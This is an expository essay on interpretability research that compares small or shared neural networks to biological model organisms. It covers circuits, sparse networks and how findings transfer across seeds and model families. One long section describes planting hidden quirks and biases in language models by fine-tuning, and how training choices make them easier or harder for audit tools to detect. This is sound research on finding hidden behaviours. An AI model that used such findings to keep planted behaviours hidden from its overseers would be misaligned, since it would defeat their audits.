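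This correlation makes it harder to tell which kind of head matters. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, the networks got worse at learning from examples, an effect that earlier researchers had also seen and credited to induction. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment but left the function-vector heads intact. In networks with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads now did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads that were not induction heads still did serious damage, and the gap between the two effects widened as the networks grew.

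In the smallest network, with 70 million weights, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Its function-vector scores were also very low, perhaps because the network was too small to develop function-vector heads. A researcher who studied only small networks would have found little sign of the mechanism that matters most in large ones.

Induction scores, by contrast, were much the same in networks of every size, so induction heads exist throughout the range. A researcher who checked only for their presence would have concluded that the finding transferred, but their contribution to learning from examples changed with size. Unlike the fly's *bicoid* gene, which is essential in one system and absent from another, induction heads show that a mechanism can be present in both systems but matter in only one.

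The original claim holds up better when tested with its own measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in networks with more than 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as the networks grew. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. A long text repeats names and phrases, which an induction head can copy, while a list of countries and capitals requires a different ability.

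In the smallest networks, however, disabling either kind of head affected this measure no more than disabling random heads did. This is surprising because the original evidence came from small networks. One possible explanation is that the first experiments used networks without MLPs, which have fewer other ways to use context. If so, leaving out the MLPs made induction heads easy to find but also made them look more important.

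Any later comparison also has to separate induction heads from function-vector heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an experiment on networks with 130 million to 1 billion weights that compares disabling the 2 percent most induction-like heads in each layer with disabling the same number of random heads. This comparison shows whether the chosen heads matter, but not whether they matter because of induction, since some of them may also be function-vector heads.

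Disabling a head in a finished network also doesn't show what that head did during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined copies of seven Pythia networks saved during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

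Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that a network learns early and that some heads later replace with a better one. These heads might instead keep doing induction alongside the newer mechanism, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. They think the first explanation fits better, because function-vector heads with low induction scores are still important. But it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. If function-vector heads did not develop, induction heads would be important to how large networks learn to use examples, even though they contribute little to that ability in the finished networks.

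## Shared and purpose-built networks

The teams that studied addition and induction mostly chose their own networks, which makes their results harder to compare. Fly geneticists avoided this problem by sharing one species. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) ask in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* what the *Drosophila melanogaster* of interpretability should be, and observe that researchers have not agreed.

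They want a shared network to be open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems and phenomena. Other groups should be able to repeat its training on public data. It should also come in several copies trained from different random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. A researcher who finds a circuit in one copy can then look for it in the others, much as biologists compared the same neuron in several crabs.

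Only the representativeness criterion concerns the target. The others concern convenience, cost and checking, as do most of the twenty criteria biologists use to choose an organism.

### Four candidates

GPT-2 small is the smallest network in the GPT-2 series, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights and 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Pythia is a family of networks that the non-profit group EleutherAI built for research and released in 2023. Its main members have between 70 million and 12 billion weights and were trained on the same public text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each, saved at different points in training. Researchers later trained five small versions, with up to 410 million weights, nine more times each from new random seeds.

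Gemma 3 is a newer family of networks from Google, with weights that anyone can download. Google also published Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders for these networks. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The fourth candidate is one of the most capable networks in existence, and its developer keeps the weights private.

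| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma 3 | Closed frontier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cheap to study | yes | in the smaller sizes | in the smaller sizes | no |
| Training that others can repeat on public data | no | yes | no | no |
| Copies from different seeds | imitations only | in the smaller sizes | no | no |
| Representative of networks now in use | poor | poor | fair | good |

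The "imitations" are five networks of the same design that Stanford researchers trained on a public substitute for GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI never released. The last row is a judgement. GPT-2 small and Pythia learned only to predict text, but developers further train most networks now in use to hold conversations and follow instructions.

Pythia does best on every criterion except the one that concerns the target. The closed network does well only on that criterion, and outsiders cannot check what its developer reports. OLMo 2 is a reasonable compromise. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and methods for every stage of training, including the conversational stages. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) uses OLMo 2 for most of its experiments for that reason.

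Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who rely on shared networks might learn true facts about how these networks are built without gaining anything of practical use, so researchers should pursue engineering goals at the same time. They also warn that studying toy networks, or a few selected abilities of larger ones, could encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter most for safety. McCarthy made a similar complaint about computer chess.

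### GPT-2 small and the indirect object

GPT-2 small became the usual choice even though it meets only the first two criteria well. It was free, ran on an ordinary computer and wrote passable English when most networks that could do so were private or much larger. Researchers then wrote software for examining it and published findings about it, which gave the next group more reason to use it. Dietrich and colleagues describe the same feedback in biology.

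One of those findings became a standard test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found has three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared earlier in the sentence.
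2. Heads in later layers carry this information to the last position, where it steers the next heads away from "John".
3. A final group of heads attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and raises its probability.

The full circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 heads. Some work against the right answer. Others are backups, which contribute little until a researcher disables the heads that normally copy the name, and then take over much of the copying. A researcher who disabled heads one at a time could therefore conclude that an important head does nothing.

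In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2 network. They also studied a task in which the network reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 percent of their heads. The network therefore seems to have a general way of picking one item from a list, which the first study had observed with names.

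In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used Pythia's saved copies to follow this and other circuits through training. In networks with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the same kinds of component appeared after similar amounts of training text. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and other heads began performing it, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger networks tended to have larger circuits.

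Other checks raised doubts about how well such circuits describe even the network in which researchers found them. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything else and checking that the network behaves much as before. Sharkey and colleagues report work by Miller and others showing that the result depends on how researchers disable the other components, and that a circuit can match the network on average while matching it poorly on individual prompts. For example, if the whole network scores "Mary" 3 points above "John" on each of two prompts, a circuit that gives leads of 6 and 0 has the same average lead but matches the network on neither prompt.

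Researchers also chose the indirect-object task because it is easy to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is good. They add that attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have gone less well, so successful circuit analyses are a misleading guide to how hard the next one will be.

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is unusual because it gives a rough success rate. They said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the network was doing. They presumably tried prompts that looked promising, so the rate for arbitrary prompts may be lower.

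The GPT-2 study explained one behaviour across many similar prompts, while the Claude study examined many behaviours, generally one prompt at a time. A group at OpenAI criticised the Claude study's method because it does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and because the connections it finds between features are too noisy to interpret outside a particular prompt. The Claude study is still better evidence about what a commercial network does, since it examined one directly, but outsiders cannot repeat it on the same network.

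### Building a network that is easier to read

The OpenAI group tried changing the network instead. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many other components. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every part of the network to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

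The researchers measured how easy the networks were to interpret on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the network has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform well when every other component's activation was fixed at its average. The circuits in a sparse network were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the network relied on it for the task.

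The quotation circuit is small enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Only 41 connections link the circuit's main components to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

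A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. The researchers predicted from this explanation that a very long list would lower the average and make the network close too few brackets. The whole network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

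The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The other two circuits are more entangled with the rest of the network than the quotation circuit is. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks, including the smallest of Pythia's main networks.

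Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of the same ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse networks to reach the frontier. They suggest building a series of them up to the ability of GPT-3, a network from 2020, to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones.

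Bolker's warning about convenient animals applies strongly to sparse networks. A sparse network is convenient because of how its connections are arranged, which is also what researchers want to learn about, whereas the forked windpipe that made Krogh's tortoise convenient was not itself the object of study. Researchers therefore need evidence that ordinary networks contain similar circuits. The shared mistake with long lists is suggestive, but two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons.

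Gao and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. The results show that the ordinary network uses similar information. But they trained the sparse network to match that particular ordinary one, so the results provide little evidence about sparse networks trained on their own.

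### Testing the tools on a known answer

If nobody knows how a system works, it is hard to tell whether a method has explained it correctly. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong*.

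Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors help with basic operations such as addition, which the games depend on in different ways. A neuroscientist who found cells in a brain that were essential to only one behaviour might wrongly conclude that they were specialised for it. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, much as a V1 neuron's does, but this revealed little about what the transistors were for.

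The methods produced results that looked reasonable but missed how the chip is organised. Nobody could have been sure of this in an animal, because there would have been no circuit diagram to compare with the results. Interpretability researchers who disable attention heads could make the same mistake by assuming that a head that matters for one task is devoted to it. The indirect-object and coloured-object circuits, for example, overlap.

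Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a trained network is a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip. Like brains, these networks combine many weighted inputs and spread processing over many units, so methods designed for brains are more likely to suit them. She also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how the networks work. A researcher who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the analysis towards it, and people who design a test system tend to build in the simple mechanisms they expect. Lindsay would instead test an explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment, as the OpenAI group did with long lists.

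Neuroscientists often assume that a neuron with a strong preference for one kind of stimulus is important for processing it. Researchers have used artificial networks to question this assumption. Lindsay cites several studies in which such preferences mattered much less than expected, and in some cases were associated with worse performance.

Networks with known algorithms are still useful for catching serious failures. Sharkey and colleagues describe programs that convert a simple algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, so that researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on a network that learned its own, messier algorithm.

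### Planted behaviours and the traces of training

Researchers make a planted-behaviour network by fine-tuning an existing network (training it a little more) until it has a chosen quirk, such as giving false advice about baking cakes. They then test whether a method can uncover the quirk. They know what they trained the network to do, but usually not how it does it. These tests therefore show whether a method can detect a behaviour, but are much weaker evidence of whether it explains the mechanism correctly.

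The test is misleading if the training also changes other things about the network, as life in the laboratory changed the N2 worm. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in 33 networks with planted behaviours, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each network and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the new network's and averaged the differences across samples.

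When the researchers translated these averages into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words at the best position related to the subject of the training. The averages should have revealed very little if the training had affected only the relevant situations. An AI agent that was given the results and could ask the networks five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of them. An agent without the results identified it for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

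Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set is about the same subject, so a network can reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the activations with the original network's values. The three networks then predicted the documents they had been trained on less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, while the third, which had changed more overall, predicted it slightly worse.

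Training on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace of this kind. A method that finds planted quirks may therefore be detecting a side effect that is absent from networks whose bad behaviour came from broader training. Adding unrelated text to the training data reduced the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten about the quirk. This is the easier fix, but in some networks it also weakened the quirk.

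### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues asked whether the way researchers plant a quirk in a network changes how easy it is to find. They trained 61 networks from two originals with about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and gave each network one of three harmless quirks. Some learned eight false facts about baking, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Others favoured Italian food when the conversation turned to food, and the rest brought up submarines in military contexts.

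The researchers used three kinds of training data: example conversations, invented documents that mention the quirk indirectly, and pairs of answers, where training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They used each kind on its own and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six ways to add the quirk to a finished network. For the seventh method, they repeated the stage of OLMo's training that uses pairs of answers, but changed or added less than 2.5 percent of the roughly 378,000 pairs. They consider this more realistic because the network learns the quirk along with everything else.

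A network that shows its quirk more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until networks with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They measured this on 435 relevant prompts, with another AI system as the judge. Most rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the network trained by the seventh method. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. The researchers also checked that an AI investigator could not easily guess the quirk from ordinary replies. Some of the document-trained submarine networks failed this check, so the researchers left most of those networks' results out of the main comparison.

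They then tried to find the quirks with four methods, mostly by comparing the activations of each network with those of its original:

- An activation oracle is a language network trained to describe another network's activations in words.
- Steering adds the average difference in activations back into the network as it writes, to exaggerate whatever the training changed.
- The logit lens applies the network's final step to activations from inside it, to show which words they favour.
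- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for the way activations change from layer to layer.

How easily these methods found a quirk depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The table gives the logit lens results from the last layer of five OLMo networks with the submarine quirk. The last column shows the share of probability on words related to the quirk.

| Training method | Replies with the quirk | Probability on related words |
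|---|---|---|
| Pairs, within OLMo's own training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Pairs alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The networks mention submarines about equally often, but the values in the last column vary twentyfold. Someone who tested the logit lens only on the network in the bottom row would think it excellent, while someone who tested it only on the network in the top row might abandon it.

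The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the original network and the tool, so there is no simple correction. Most consistently, activation oracles and steering did worst, or nearly worst, on networks that had learned the quirk during the normal training stage. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk. Generating the submarine data differently also made that quirk harder to find, even with the same training method.

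Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had reported. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo networks, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups used different measures and Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant. If unrelated data weakens a quirk, that could explain some of the earlier improvement.

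The researchers also trained 96 "student" networks to imitate replies from "teacher" networks that already had a quirk. Each student's teacher came from the other family. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in the students, compared with 41.1 percent in the networks trained directly. The rate fell to 5.6 percent when the teacher had learned from pairs of answers. This may be because the students never saw the unnatural training text, only their teachers' fairly ordinary replies.

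A harder test is not always more realistic. The case for the seventh training method is that it resembles how developers train networks, while the case for students is mostly that they are easy to make and hard to interpret. To find out which of them resembles a network with a naturally acquired quirk, researchers would need some natural quirks they already understood. This is the extrapolator's circle again, though even a few well-studied natural cases would help.

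The experiments have several limits. The quirks were harmless, and networks this small may be unable to learn more sophisticated behaviour such as deliberate deception. The seventh method altered only one stage of training, so a quirk introduced at an earlier stage might leave different traces. Shuffling the training data made little difference, which suggests that chance did not cause the main results. But the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk, which their tools rarely found.

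The tools generally worked better when the original network was available for comparison, but a researcher studying a frontier network often has no suitable original. Published tools did not solve this problem. The group applied Gemma Scope 2 to twelve of the Gemma networks, using prompts unrelated to the quirks, and only one network scored above the level expected from noise. The group tested a single set of features from one layer, so other sets might do better.

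### Damaged networks

A quirk can also be hard to find because training has damaged the network. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a network with a planted behaviour should show the quirk reliably, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original network does. All eleven earlier studies in their comparison had measured the first, but none had fully measured all three. In one example, two networks gave false baking advice equally often, but one had become so poor at ordinary conversation that it repeated itself.

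A re-examination of 19 of the OLMo networks from *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in networks that had kept more of their general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76 (1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly). The lens also worked better in networks that were still good at conversation. So careless training can distort a test in either direction, by leaving traces that make a quirk too easy to find or by doing damage that hides it.

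This pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in networks that answer medical questions, and studied 163 that had learned them well enough. The Jacobian lens revealed more in networks with the racial bias when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in networks with the bias about sex when they had kept more of their conversational skill. These results are all correlations, so they cannot show that damage itself makes a tool work worse.

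They advise against routinely mixing in general conversations. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the networks' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original network's, partly because the networks picked up the style of the added conversations. Their unmixed medical networks also had almost none of the traces that mixing is supposed to remove. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible. Whether mixing helps depends on which of these two defects a network has, so researchers have to measure both.

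Wang, Bau and Wallace prefer to train on pairs of answers and then move the weights part of the way back towards the original:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the network keeps all the new training, and at q = 0 it is the original. For one network with the age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the network's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak. The network at q = 0.8 is a better test if a realistic quirk leaves everything else unchanged, but ordinary training that produces a bias might change other things too.

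## Where organisms and networks differ

Biologists often study a stand-in because they cannot experiment on the organism they want to understand. They cannot breed people to look for mutations, or put electrodes into healthy human brains for basic research. Interpretability researchers who have a network's weights can do the equivalent experiments on the network itself, so they need a better reason than biologists do to study a stand-in.

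### Access to every part

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah writes that his job studying artificial neural networks is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network without noise while it processes millions of inputs, and he can return to the same neurons later for more measurements. He also knows the sign and strength of every connection, which the worm's wiring diagram does not show, and he can edit any of them. In one project he mentions, researchers rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced their version in.

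Different groups can also study the same individual network. Two neuroscientists who work on mice study different brains, and each loses access when the animal dies. Olah and his colleagues all know that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars. They also know thousands of its other neurons fairly well, and use them as starting points for exploring the rest.

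Perfect copies have a drawback, though. If two groups run the same experiment on the same file and get the same result, they have confirmed each other's work but learned nothing about other networks. Biologists who measured several crabs could hardly miss the variation between them, but an interpretability researcher has to deliberately train or find a second, separately trained network to see any.

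Full access also doesn't reveal what a component is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, which exaggerates the region's role. In networks, disabling attention heads often understates their role instead, because later components make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

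A researcher who has the weights of both networks can check any step when following Steel's procedure, which makes a stand-in more informative. But a stand-in is also less necessary, because the researcher can start with the target instead.

### When the target is out of reach

Researchers still use stand-ins for large networks because the analysis is expensive and slow, and because developers keep many weights private. Most direct searches for circuits have used networks with about 8 billion weights or fewer, according to Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They tested whether a circuit from a small network can save work in a larger one, using the versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 3 billion weights:

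1. They scored each of the 528 attention heads and MLPs in the small network by its importance to a task.
2. They used a large table of numbers to convert these into predicted scores for the 700 components of the larger network.
3. To learn the table, they ran the larger network on prompts with the key information changed, and restored each component's normal activation in proportion to its predicted score. They adjusted the table until the network's output was close to normal.
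4. They then predicted the circuit for a task that they had not used to learn the table.

To test a prediction, the researchers kept the normal activations of only the top-ranked components and measured how much of the network's performance remained, averaging over circuits of different sizes. A random table scored 0.25. The predicted circuits averaged 0.44 over six tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found by searching the larger network directly.

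The prediction probably did better partly because the direct search was poor. On three of the six tasks, including the indirect-object task, the search scored no more than 0.03 above the random table. The table had also learned something about the larger network by itself. On one task it scored 0.47 with the small network's scores intact and still scored 0.40 when the researchers scrambled them. The method worked less well when the two networks differed more in size, and much less well in another family, Qwen-2.5.

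These results support using a small network as a guide to a slightly larger relative. They are little help with closed networks, because the researchers had to intervene on the larger network to learn the table. Outsiders studying a closed network have to use a stand-in and can't check whether it is a good one.

### Inherited and repeated solutions

Biologists can often justify generalising from one species to another by shared ancestry, as with the Hox genes of flies and mice. Two networks trained from different random weights have no common ancestor, so if they contain the same circuit, training must have produced it separately in each.

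In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he labelled a rough note, Olah compared the way the same features and circuits seem to form in different networks to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of echolocation in dolphins and bats. He added that the best-known cases of convergent evolution involve shared abilities, whereas matching circuits are shared internal parts. He thought this was perhaps most like the same mutation arising independently in several species, which is a stronger form of convergence than a shared ability.

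Shared ancestry and convergence lead to different kinds of similarity. Related species can share an arbitrary detail because both inherited it and neither has lost it. Separately trained networks should share mainly what their training data, design and objective push them towards. Developers often use similar designs and internet text, and the same objective of predicting the next token, so their networks are trained under conditions more alike than those in which dolphins and bats live. But if a task has several good solutions, as modular addition does with the Clock and Pizza algorithms, networks trained under similar conditions may still learn different ones.

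Some of the similarity between networks may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares networks with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and reports an average similarity of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. It attributes part of the trained networks' similarity to their shared architecture. Perhaps an untrained network changes its input so little that any two of them look alike. A researcher who measures only trained networks cannot tell how much of their similarity comes from training.

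A fine-tuned network has an ancestor, because it starts with its parent's weights. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. An open network is therefore a good stand-in for a fine-tuned version of itself, arguably better than one species is for another, because the researcher knows exactly what the descendant inherited. A large enough change in the training objective may make the original network a poor stand-in. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a shift in mechanisms when networks are retrained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

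Distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, is a weaker form of descent. The student acquires the teacher's behaviour but may produce it by a different mechanism, unless it also starts with some of the teacher's weights. Meta made the two small Llama networks in Shao and colleagues' main test by cutting down one larger network and training the smaller versions partly on the outputs of bigger networks. Their common origin may be one reason circuits carried over so well between them.

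### Studying how a network came to be

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language networks change during training, thinks interpretability researchers should learn more from evolutionary biology than from neuroscience. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In her version, nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.

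Her example is a kind of neuron in image-recognition networks that responds strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats, and so looks essential for recognising that class. But when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better. The neurons may be like vestigial organs, left over from an earlier stage. Disabling one in the finished network might not reveal this, because by then it may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that removing it would do damage whatever its function.

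Saphra prefers to ask whether a structure and an ability appear together. In one type of language network, an internal structure formed just before the network rapidly improved at some difficult points of grammar. She also compares training runs. If runs with more of a structure behave differently but are otherwise the same, the structure and the behaviour are probably linked.

Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the fly, but AI researchers can retrain a small network as often as their budget allows, which is a strong argument for using small networks as stand-ins for large ones. Saphra complains that companies rarely release copies from the middle of training, and that outsiders can hardly ever examine more than one run of a large network. Pythia provides both mid-training copies and multiple runs. Even so, few researchers check whether their findings hold across runs and points in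 training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, nobody typically knows whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained from another seed or at an earlier point in training.

### What copies from different seeds share

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how much such copies share. They recorded the activity of every MLP neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most closely with its own. They subtracted the correlation expected if the other copy's neurons were randomly mixed together, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

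Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of a network that had the same design and training data. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or a little over 1 percent, passed their test for universality. In GPT-2 small the figure was about 4 percent. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One, for example, responded when the previous token contained a comma. Because the copies were so similar, Gurnee and colleagues expected networks that differ more to have less in common.

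The copies may still have worked in similar ways despite the low figure. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish networks that have matching parts from networks that follow the same steps or represent the same information. If two networks followed the same steps but divided the work differently among their neurons, this test would find few matches.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across copies of the same network. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, most of them 50 times, and recorded where every head attended on 100 prompts. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In one network with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper networks had less stable middle layers, and longer prompts made the differences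 larger.

Even 0.70 may be too high, because many heads in language networks put most of their attention on the first token, which would make heads with different functions look alike. The measure also leaves out what a head does with the information it collects. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, was more consistent between copies than the heads were. They measured the two differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

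Training with a penalty on large weights made the heads of the deeper networks much more consistent across seeds, and hardly changed how well the networks predicted text. So whether a finding in a stand-in network carries over to another seed can depend on a training setting that is hard to detect from the network's performance.

Apparent differences between networks can also come from the tool used to compare them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that when researchers train several sparse autoencoders on one network from different seeds, some features appear nearly every time. Many others rarely reappear individually, although together they cover much the same range of activations. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92 percent of features had a match in a second autoencoder when each had 512 features, but only 55 percent when each had 32,768.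 A researcher who compares two networks this way first has to find out how often autoencoders trained on the same network produce different features.

A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once, has the opposite bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) warns that crosscoder training favours features that both networks share. This may make the networks look more alike than they are.

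### Five seeds out of five

Suppose a researcher trains five copies of a network from different seeds, keeps everything else the same, and finds a certain circuit in all five. How likely is the next copy to have it? Let p be the proportion of seeds that would produce the circuit. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the answer. When s of n copies have had the circuit, the probability that the next one will is

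(s + 1)/(n + 2) = (5 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 6/7

or about 86 percent. This is less secure than it sounds. The probability that the next five copies will all have the circuit is 6/11, or about 55 percent.

Both figures apply only to the recipe the researcher used, meaning its design, data, objective and training settings. A second recipe has its own proportion, and the five copies are not a sample from it. Without other information, the rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 1/2, for the first copy from the second recipe. Fifty successful copies from the original recipe would raise its figure to 51/52 and leave the second recipe's at 1/2.

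Studying many networks trained with one recipe does not by itself show how networks trained with another will behave. A researcher might have other good reasons to expect similar behavior, for instance if the recipes differ only in the size of the training set. To predict how a new recipe will behave, one network from each of ten varied recipes would usually be more useful than fifty networks from one. Worm biologists had the same problem with N2, the standard laboratory strain of *C. elegans*, because findings in N2 did not always hold in other strains.

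### Comparing families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) looks for the indirect-object circuit in three models trained with different recipes: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Each uses about a billion weights per token. Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attend, disabled each group, and measured the change in how often the model gave the right name.

| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
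|---|---|---|---|
| attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| attend to the right answer | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different group mattered most in each network. Across four tasks and three networks, no two of the twelve combinations had both the same main mechanism and a similar effect size.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the indirect-object task, which conflicts with the original study of how the model does it and raises doubts about the set-up. Disabling previous-token heads, many of which are in early layers, may damage much more than one circuit. A comparison that uses one kind of sentence may also exaggerate the differences between networks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with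 one version of the task often fails on another version, even in the same network.

Comparisons of features are more encouraging. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single sparse autoencoder that works on networks from four families after a translation step. The researchers examined only 590 of its 32,768 features, comparing the inputs that activated each one most strongly in different networks. The median overlap was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical sets of inputs.

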